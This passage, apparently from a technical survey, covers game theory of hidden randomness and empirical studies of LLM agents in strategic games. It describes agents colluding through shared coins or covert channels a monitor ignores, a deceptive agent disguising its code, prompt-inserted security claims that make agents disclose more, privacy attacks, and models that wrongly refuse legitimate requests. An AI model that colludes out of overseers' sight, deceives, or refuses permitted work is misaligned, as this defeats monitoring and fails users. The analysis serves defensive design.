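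J(h) = max over p with H(p) ≤ h of min over b of E_p[u(A, b)].

Here A is the player's move, drawn from the distribution p, b is the adversary's move, and u is the player's payoff. In the example of the guard and the smuggler, the smuggler always uses the gate the guard is less likely to watch, so the fraction of vans seized equals the probability that the guard is at that gate. A fair coin has one bit of entropy and lets the guard seize half the vans. With half a bit, the most balanced coin possible lands on its rarer side 11% of the time, so J(½) is about 0.11.

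Over many nights, the guard can do better by saving its random bits for some of them. On half the nights it stands at gate 1 and seizes nothing. On the other half it tosses a fair coin to choose a gate and seizes a van half the time. This uses half a bit a night on average and seizes 0.25 vans a night, more than twice as many as before. The result is the same even if the smuggler knows exactly which nights are predictable.

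The best average from mixing different kinds of round is the concave envelope of J (J_cav), the lowest concave curve that never falls below J. In matching pennies, J lies below the straight line joining its endpoints between 0 and 1 bits, so the envelope is that line, J_cav(h) = h/2.

Valizadeh and Gohari (2017), in *Playing Games with Bounded Entropy*, show that the same curve gives the answer when some of the randomness leaks. In every round the player receives a fresh draw of X, its only source of randomness, and the adversary sees a related signal Y. Both see all past moves. In the long run, the most that the player can secure is

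J_cav(H(X|Y)).

Gossner and Vieille proved the case without leakage in 2002. If the guard receives one fair bit a night and the smuggler sees 30% of them, H(X|Y) is 0.7 and the guard can secure 0.35.

The guard doesn't have to know which bits leaked. Suppose the smuggler has seen one of two bits. Whichever bit it saw, it still has only a 50% chance of guessing whether their sum is odd or even, so the guard can use the sum. The proof applies the same idea to long blocks of play. In each block, the player feeds the bits from the previous block through a scrambling function that turns them into moves. If the moves need slightly less entropy than H(X|Y) supplies, some function makes them almost independent of everything the adversary has seen. The player earns little in the first block, but this has little effect in a long game.

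The player's moves are a function of its random draws, so they can't contain more hidden entropy than the draws do. An adversary that picks its best reply in every round therefore keeps the player's average payoff at or below J_cav(H(X|Y)).

Shannon entropy was an unreliable guide to the risk of a single correct guess, but it is the right measure here because the source supplies independent draws over a long game, so lucky and unlucky stretches average out. It is less clear how long the game must be. In a later paper with the same main title, Valizadeh and Gohari (2019) prove that the shortfall after n rounds is at most √(log n)/n^(1/4) times a constant that depends on the game. At 10,000 rounds this expression is about 0.36, more than the 0.25 the guard hoped for, so the guarantee is useless unless the constant is small. If the player receives all its random draws before the game starts,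 the expression becomes √(log n)/√n, or about 0.04. These are upper limits, and the shortfall can be much smaller in simple cases. For example, a guard who receives a secret fair bit every other night can use it directly, without blocks.

### Making a shared coin from past moves

In the port example where a search takes two guards, the guards randomize independently and can't communicate privately. After each night, each guard knows where the other stood. If the smuggler doesn't always find out, the guards' past positions give them shared randomness that is partly hidden from the smuggler. Gossner and Tomala (2007), in *Secret Correlation in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, calculate how much a team can gain from this.

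Suppose an informant sees both guards' positions on half the nights, chosen at random, and the smuggler learns nothing else, not even which vans got through. The guards can follow a three-night cycle:

- On one night they toss separate coins. Their positions contain two random bits, and since the smuggler sees them half the time, they add one hidden bit to the guards' stock on average.
- On the other two nights they take a bit from the stock and both go to the gate it indicates. They use two bits, but the informant misses half of these nights too, so on average one of the two bits is still secret and they can use it again.

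The guards first build up a stock of hidden bits over a run of nights with separate coins. After that, they gain two bits and use two in each cycle, so the stock never runs out. They seize (¼ + ½ + ½)/3 = 5/12, or about 42%, of the vans, compared with 25% if they never coordinated.

In general, let Q be the shared randomness that the team uses in a round, A its moves, and S what the adversary sees. The constraint, averaged over the different kinds of round, is H(Q, A | S) ≥ H(Q). The adversary must be left with at least as much uncertainty as the team uses up. The team then has to balance moves that pay well now against moves that create secrets for later. For the guards, the same simple plan gives these results with better or worse informants:

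| Nights that the informant misses | Nights on which the guards coordinate | Vans seized |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 25% |
| 10% | 18% | 30% |
| 50% | 67% | 42% |
| All | All | 50% |

If the smuggler sees everything, the guards have no shared secret and lose the benefit completely. Gossner and Tomala assumed that the team also sees the adversary's signals, so the guards would know which nights the informant had reported. Valizadeh and Gohari prove that the team can do equally well without this knowledge, because scrambling works on past positions as it does on leaked coins.

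The guards need to know how much leaks on average, because a team that underestimates the leak can do worse than one that never tries to coordinate. If they plan for an informant who misses half the nights but the smuggler actually sees them all, the smuggler can compute every bit in their stock. It will then avoid the guards on the two nights when they coordinate, and they will seize only a twelfth of the vans, a third of what they would have seized by flipping separate coins.

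### What this means for defenders and colluders

More simply, most defending teams can load the same secret key into every agent before deployment and use it to generate coin tosses. A smuggler limited to efficient programs can't tell the output of a good generator from real coin tosses, so two guards with a shared key can seize almost exactly half the vans. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it measures randomness by entropy, which ignores limits on computing power. By that measure, a 128-bit key spread over a million nights supplies only about 0.0001 bits a night, with which even a single guard could secure almost nothing.

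The entropy results matter when teammates could never share a key, or when someone may have stolen it. A stolen key is worse than none, because the smuggler can use it to avoid the guards every night. If the key has leaked with probability r, guards who follow it seize (1 − r)/2 of the vans, which is better than flipping separate coins only when r is below one half. Changing the key frequently keeps r low. If the guards can't replace the key but have a slow private line, they can use the line to share new coin flips. *Communication Requirements for Generating Correlated Random Variables* (2008) studies a team with a secure channel of limited capacity. At the port, a line that carries half a bit a night lets the guards coordinate on half the nights and seize at least 37.5% of the vans.

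The same calculations describe an attack in which two agents in a market collude against a third, which takes the smuggler's place in the port example. The victim succeeds in three rounds out of four if the colluders act separately, but in only two out of four if they share a coin. A victim that estimates its worst case by assuming that the others randomise independently will therefore overestimate how well it can do. Publishing every move promptly would stop colluders from making coins out of their past moves, but it wouldn't affect a key they already share. They could also pass each other one bit a round through a channel that a monitor ignores, which is the worry behind strategic confinement. But publication would stop a team of defenders from making coins out of past moves too, so an operator should consider which agents' moves to reveal and to whom.

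The results also apply to agents that punish a cheat, as in many protocols for secret sharing and for replacing a mediator. The punishers are a team and the cheat is their adversary. If the punishers can't share hidden randomness, the cheat may keep more than the designer calculated, and the threat of punishment may be too weak to deter cheating. Basilico and colleagues suggest using their algorithms to find the harshest punishment that agents can impose without coordinating.

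All these results treat the game as zero-sum, with one payoff for the whole team. This is reasonable for guards with one employer but less so for agents with different owners. *Co-opetition Equilibrium in Adversarial Team Games with Heterogeneous Utilities* (2025) studies the second case. Suppose a seizure is worth $100 to each guard and standing at gate 2 costs a guard $60 in discomfort. When the shared coin picks gate 2, going there earns each guard an average of $50 from seizures, which is less than the $60 cost, so both would rather stay at gate 1, and the smuggler will soon learn that gate 2 is always unguarded.

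## Checking the models against real AI agents

The penalties, threats and equilibria described so far work only on agents that respond to their payoffs and understand their situation. Language models are not guaranteed to do either. Researchers tested both assumptions in 2025 and 2026, mostly on models cheaper or older than the strongest available by the end of 2026.

### Cooperation that depends on the prompt

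In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had agents built on Google's Gemini Pro play two games. In the first, two agents bid for shares of a network's capacity. Each receives a share in proportion to its bid, and its payoff is twice that share minus the bid. In the Nash equilibrium, both agents bid 0.5 and receive a payoff of 0.5.

Agents told to maximise their earnings from the current round settled at this equilibrium. With a second prompt, agents were told that the game had ten rounds, that everyone would save money if everyone bid less, and that they should match low bids and punish high ones. In one run the bids fell to 0.1 and 0.2 by the second round. Yao and colleagues conclude that agents tend to cooperate when given the opportunity, but these agents were also given a strategy for cooperating. Agents told only to maximise their earnings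 over many rounds changed their moves slowly, and their final moves depended on their random first moves.

The second game was Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce. An agent that chooses quantity x earns x × (15 − total quantity). In equilibrium, two agents each choose 5 and earn 25, but each would earn about 28 if both chose 3.75. In one run the agents started at 5 and reached 3.75 by the fifth round. When the experimenters made one agent raise its quantity, the other retaliated, then resumed cooperating once the first had cut back. Cooperation weakened near the end, when one agent chose 4.5 in round nine and 5.25 in round ten. Full backward induction would have ruled out cooperation from the start, so the agents seem to have applied it only to the final rounds.

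Larger groups of agents behaved erratically when they saw only the sum of everyone's moves, although an agent needs only that sum to work out its earnings. A designer therefore can't assume that two mathematically equivalent ways of presenting a game will produce the same behaviour.

Cooperation between agents can also harm everyone else. The network operator collects 1 in equilibrium, but only 0.3 if the agents bid 0.1 and 0.2. Two agents bidding for the lift contract could likewise cooperate to keep the price high without exchanging a message.

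### Contributions that ignore the risk

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses a game about preventing a shared disaster. Six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds they put 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool. If the pool reaches 120, they keep whatever they have left. If it doesn't, a disaster destroys all their savings with probability p. If the players split the target equally, each keeps 20 units. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40 × (1 − p) on average. Reaching the target is therefore best for the group only if p is above ½.

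The study covered 3,950 games and five models of the kind that companies might deploy in large numbers. When six copies of one model played together, four of the five models contributed about 20 units per player at every positive level of risk. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero, which wasted their money.

The original prompt said that the group "must" reach the target and never stated the player's own goal, so the agents may just have been doing as they were told. Huynh and colleagues therefore tried neutral wording, which made little difference at zero risk for most models, and then added that only the agent's own payoff mattered. The table shows the average contribution per player:

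| | No risk, original prompt | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the group | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Stating the goal stopped most of the waste at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed a little at low risk and the full share at high risk. A very risk-averse player might reasonably contribute 20 units at either of these risk levels. But risk aversion can't explain contributing after the target has become unreachable, as Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 did. In groups with five scripted partners who never contributed, each model put in another 11 or 12 units on average after that point.

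In 1,000 games with scripted partners, the models played perfectly in only 186, and in all of those the perfect strategy was the equal split they usually chose anyway. Three of the models mostly answered correctly when asked which of two plans would pay more on average, and their answers changed with the risk, but their contributions hardly did. An analyst therefore can't establish that an agent is rational by questioning it about the game. The result also matters for penalties, because a fine deters an agent only if the agent acts on the probability of being caught.

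### Agents that write programs for each other to read

Readable code supports cooperation only if agents can understand it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave models 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the programs' descriptive names and comments, and 84% of the time when they scrambled every name in the code. An agent that misjudges one program in eight could lose a lot to a rival that writes misleading code.

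In the main experiment, agents built on the model Kimi-K2 wrote new programs in each of ten rounds, after seeing their rival's previous program. The researchers told some agents to maximise their score, some to do so cooperatively, and some to deceive when it helped. The selfish and deceptive agents took moderate advantage of the cooperative ones, according to Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, who measured this by scores rather than by counting exploited programs. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents, although one planned to disguise a search through its rival's possible replies as a "slightly improved greedy heuristic".

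In a separate test, DeepSeek-V3 wrote pairs of programs that decided whether to cooperate by judging how similar their code was. Over ten games of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After a round in which both had cooperated, they cooperated again 305 times out of 306. The test shows that a model can write such programs without first agreeing on the code with its partner. But the prompt asked for programs of this kind and suggested that they start by cooperating, so the test doesn't show that a selfish agent would choose to write them.

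After the first round of the main experiment, the programs relied much less on reading their rival's code and more on how the rival had behaved. Repeated play may therefore explain much of their cooperation. Two lift firms that choose only once whether to share their records would have no such history to rely on.

### Agents that can't tell whether they are safe

In the NDAI proposal, an inventor's agent should disclose everything, because the secure hardware deletes what was disclosed if there is no deal. But the agent has to know that it is inside such hardware, and a language model can get this information only from the text it receives. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested how ten models respond to that text. Each model played a seller answering a buyer's questions about ten inventions, under four conditions and with five repetitions, for 2,000 runs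 in total. Another model scored each reply from 0 (nothing disclosed) to 1 (everything disclosed).

| What the agent was told | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| The environment is not secure | 0.303 |
| The environment is secure, with no means of checking | 0.445 |
| The environment is secure, and a check passes | 0.468 |
| The environment is secure, but a check fails | 0.091 |

An unsupported claim of security raised disclosure by almost half, so anyone who can insert a sentence into the agent's instructions could get it to reveal more. A successful check added little on average because the models reacted in opposite ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.237 to 0.640, while GPT-4o's fell by 0.531. A failed check reduced disclosure in all ten models.

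None of the agents ran inside secure hardware, and the tool that checked for it returned a made-up result. A cautious agent could reasonably distrust that result, so disclosing little after a successful check is not necessarily a mistake. But that doesn't explain why some models disclosed less after a successful check than after no check. A safer design would have an ordinary program verify the hardware's signature and release the invention to the agent only if the signature is valid.

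### Secrets that agents volunteer

Real agents often leak information more directly than Rani's simulated negotiators, which revealed their limits through the pattern of their offers. *ConVerse* (2025) tested seven models with 864 attacks hidden in conversations about travel, property and insurance. The 611 attacks on privacy succeeded between 37% and 88% of the time, depending on the test. The more capable models completed their tasks better but leaked more.

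An agent can leak private information without being attacked. *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes agents that make a legitimate request and support it with a private fact that nobody asked for. In one scenario, the same model leaked in one run but not in another that differed only in its random seed, so a single run without a leak is weak evidence that an agent keeps secrets.

Telling agents to be more guarded can make them refuse legitimate requests. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, the study with the used Honda, tested 13 models and found that most fell into two groups. On new test items, the first group leaked a secret in 18% of conversations and wrongly refused a legitimate request in 9%. The second leaked in only 1% but wrongly refused in 82%. If an owner's tasks resemble the test items, the second group is the better choice only if a leak is more than about four times as harmful as a wrongful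 refusal. Special prompts and further training could reduce one kind of failure while increasing the other, but did not eliminate both.

Faults in the test can also raise measured leak rates. *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026) repeated an earlier negotiation study and found that that study's code had given agents unintended access to private information. Correcting the code reduced the measured leakage for Llama-3-8B from 69% to zero.

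### Agents that fail to agree

Byzantine agreement is a useful test because the only goal it requires of the agents is to agree. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents could settle on one of the numbers they had started with. Even when every agent was honest, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Just mentioning that malicious agents might be present lowered the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, although there were none. Adding real malicious agents lowered the success rate further, mainly by preventing the group from finishing. The honest agents rarely settled on a wrong answer.

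In theory, a suitable algorithm for reaching agreement exists if fewer than a third of the agents are malicious, but agents may not find it when someone asks them to agree. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) tested this with 15 honest agents built on the small model Llama-3.2-3B, a group that could in theory withstand seven malicious agents. With two malicious agents, the honest ones agreed in only one of ten runs at the standard setting.

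Anand and Pappas then added a simple filter from the classical theory. If up to f agents may be malicious, each honest agent's program discards the f highest and f lowest proposals and passes the rest to the model. With the filter, all ten runs succeeded. The designer doesn't need to know the exact number of malicious agents, because a filter set for six also worked in every run with four, two or none. However, the malicious agents did not know about the filter and were instructed to push towards the extremes, which the filter removes. Subtler proposals from within the honest range might get past it.

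Where possible, ordinary code should run the whole protocol, and the language model should supply only the private input. A model that carries out a secret-sharing protocol by writing the messages itself can break it by accident, and no incentive will prevent that.

### Copies that fail together

In the disaster game, copies of Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 units a round for nine rounds, then almost all contributed nothing in the last round. They therefore reached the target in only 2% of games, although repeating their previous move would have been enough every time. Mixing models helped only if the group had some slack. Five copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite with one of Qwen3-235B succeeded in 11 of 30 games, because Gemini contributed exactly its share and one missing contribution was enough to miss the target. Copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 contributed slightly more than their share and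 could usually cover the shortfall.

Reliability calculations usually assume that failures are independent. Suppose seven agents replace a mediator with a protocol that withstands two malicious agents, and each agent has a 5% chance of misbehaving. If they fail independently, three or more misbehave about 0.4% of the time. If they are copies that always fail together, all seven misbehave 5% of the time, so the protocol's limit is exceeded about 13 times as often.

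As with the five auction servers, an unpredictable agent and all its copies should count together towards t. To keep t at 2, the designer could use at least four models, with no more than two copies of each. Allowing three copies of a model would mean raising t to 3 and using at least ten agents.

Using different developers' models doesn't guarantee independence. All ten models in Bottazzi and Park's experiment disclosed less after a failed security check, so an attacker who could forge such a failure might disrupt negotiations between agents from every developer at once. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that the number of compromised agents can grow during operation, as a malicious text spreads between agents or a faulty component reaches many of them. Its conclusion that classical guarantees don't apply to networks of language models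 goes too far, because the classical theory already lets malicious agents behave in any way, including at random. The guarantees fail when the number of bad agents exceeds t, or when the supposedly honest agents don't follow the protocol.

### Whether more capable agents fit the theory better

These failures may be temporary. An agent that reasons better should notice more of its opportunities and make fewer mistakes, and so act more like the rational player in the proofs. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for this in *CoopEval*. They collected more than 50,000 decisions from six models in four games where selfish play hurts the group, and told each model to maximise its own points. When the models played once, with no way to enforce cooperation, the five newer ones almost always made the selfish choice that theory predicts. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half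 the time in most of the games.

The newer models also cooperated more when the rules made cooperation worthwhile. On a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates, average payoffs rose from 0.07 to 0.59 when the same players met repeatedly, to 0.70 when they could delegate to a mediator, and to 0.80 when they could sign contracts about payments. Tewolde and colleagues then simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common, and average payoffs under all three rules rose to at least 0.99.

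The theory of reputation fits the agents' behavior less well. When players changed partners each round but could see one another's records, payoffs reached only 0.23 to 0.32. Low payoffs alone don't show that the agents were irrational, since universal defection is also an equilibrium. But the agents cooperated more when further rounds were less likely, even though a rational player would then have less reason to protect its reputation. They also did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma, perhaps because their training data contained many discussions of it.

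The prompts probably explain much of the difference between these selfish models and the generous ones in the disaster game, because Tewolde and colleagues stated each player's goal and the original disaster prompt did not. But even when the prompt stated the goal, most models in the disaster game failed to adjust to the risk. More capable agents seem to act more like the rational players in the theory when the goal is explicit and the game is familiar. The evidence for unfamiliar games is much weaker, and *ConVerse* found that more capable models were worse at keeping secrets.

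Perfect rationality would not make a system secure either. A protocol that works only because its agents habitually pay a fair share would fail once a more capable agent kept the money instead. Designers should therefore make compliance profitable, even if today's agents comply without a reward, and still allow for some agents that ignore their payoffs.

### How to test an agent's response to incentives

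An analyst who wants to rely on incentives can combine the methods of these studies:

1. Calculate what a rational agent would do, and find a point where its best move changes, such as a risk of ½ in the disaster game.
2. Vary the payoffs on both sides of that point while keeping the wording the same. Then vary the wording while keeping the payoffs the same. Behaviour should change in the first test and not in the second.
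3. Include situations in which a move can't possibly help, such as paying into a pool that is already full. These reveal habits without requiring any assumption about the agent's attitude to risk.
4. Pair the agent with scripted partners, for which the analyst can calculate the best response exactly.
5. Fill every position with copies of one model, then replace one copy with a different model.
6. Repeat the tests whenever the model or its prompt changes. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Qwen3-32B belonged to the group that refused selectively, while Qwen3.5-27B refused most requests.

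The analyst should also measure how large an incentive has to be before the agent reliably responds to it. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) measured this for older models choosing which group to join, by finding the difference in value below which their choices became nearly random. If an agent reliably responds only to differences of more than $2,000, the $45,000 penalty in the earlier example would not reliably deter it, because that penalty made cheating only $1,000 worse than complying on average.

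Guo and colleagues also measured how consistently agents answer the same question. An agent that repeats its choice 95% of the time has only about a 60% chance of doing so in all of ten independent decisions. Across 2,400 trials, the proportion of groupings that no agent preferred to leave rose from 41.8% with an ordinary prompt to 73.2% with one that guided the agents through the comparison.

Small samples can make an agent look safer than it is. If an agent never misbehaves in ten independent games, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 games without a failure. Six copies of an agent playing one game count as one observation, because they all respond to the same history.
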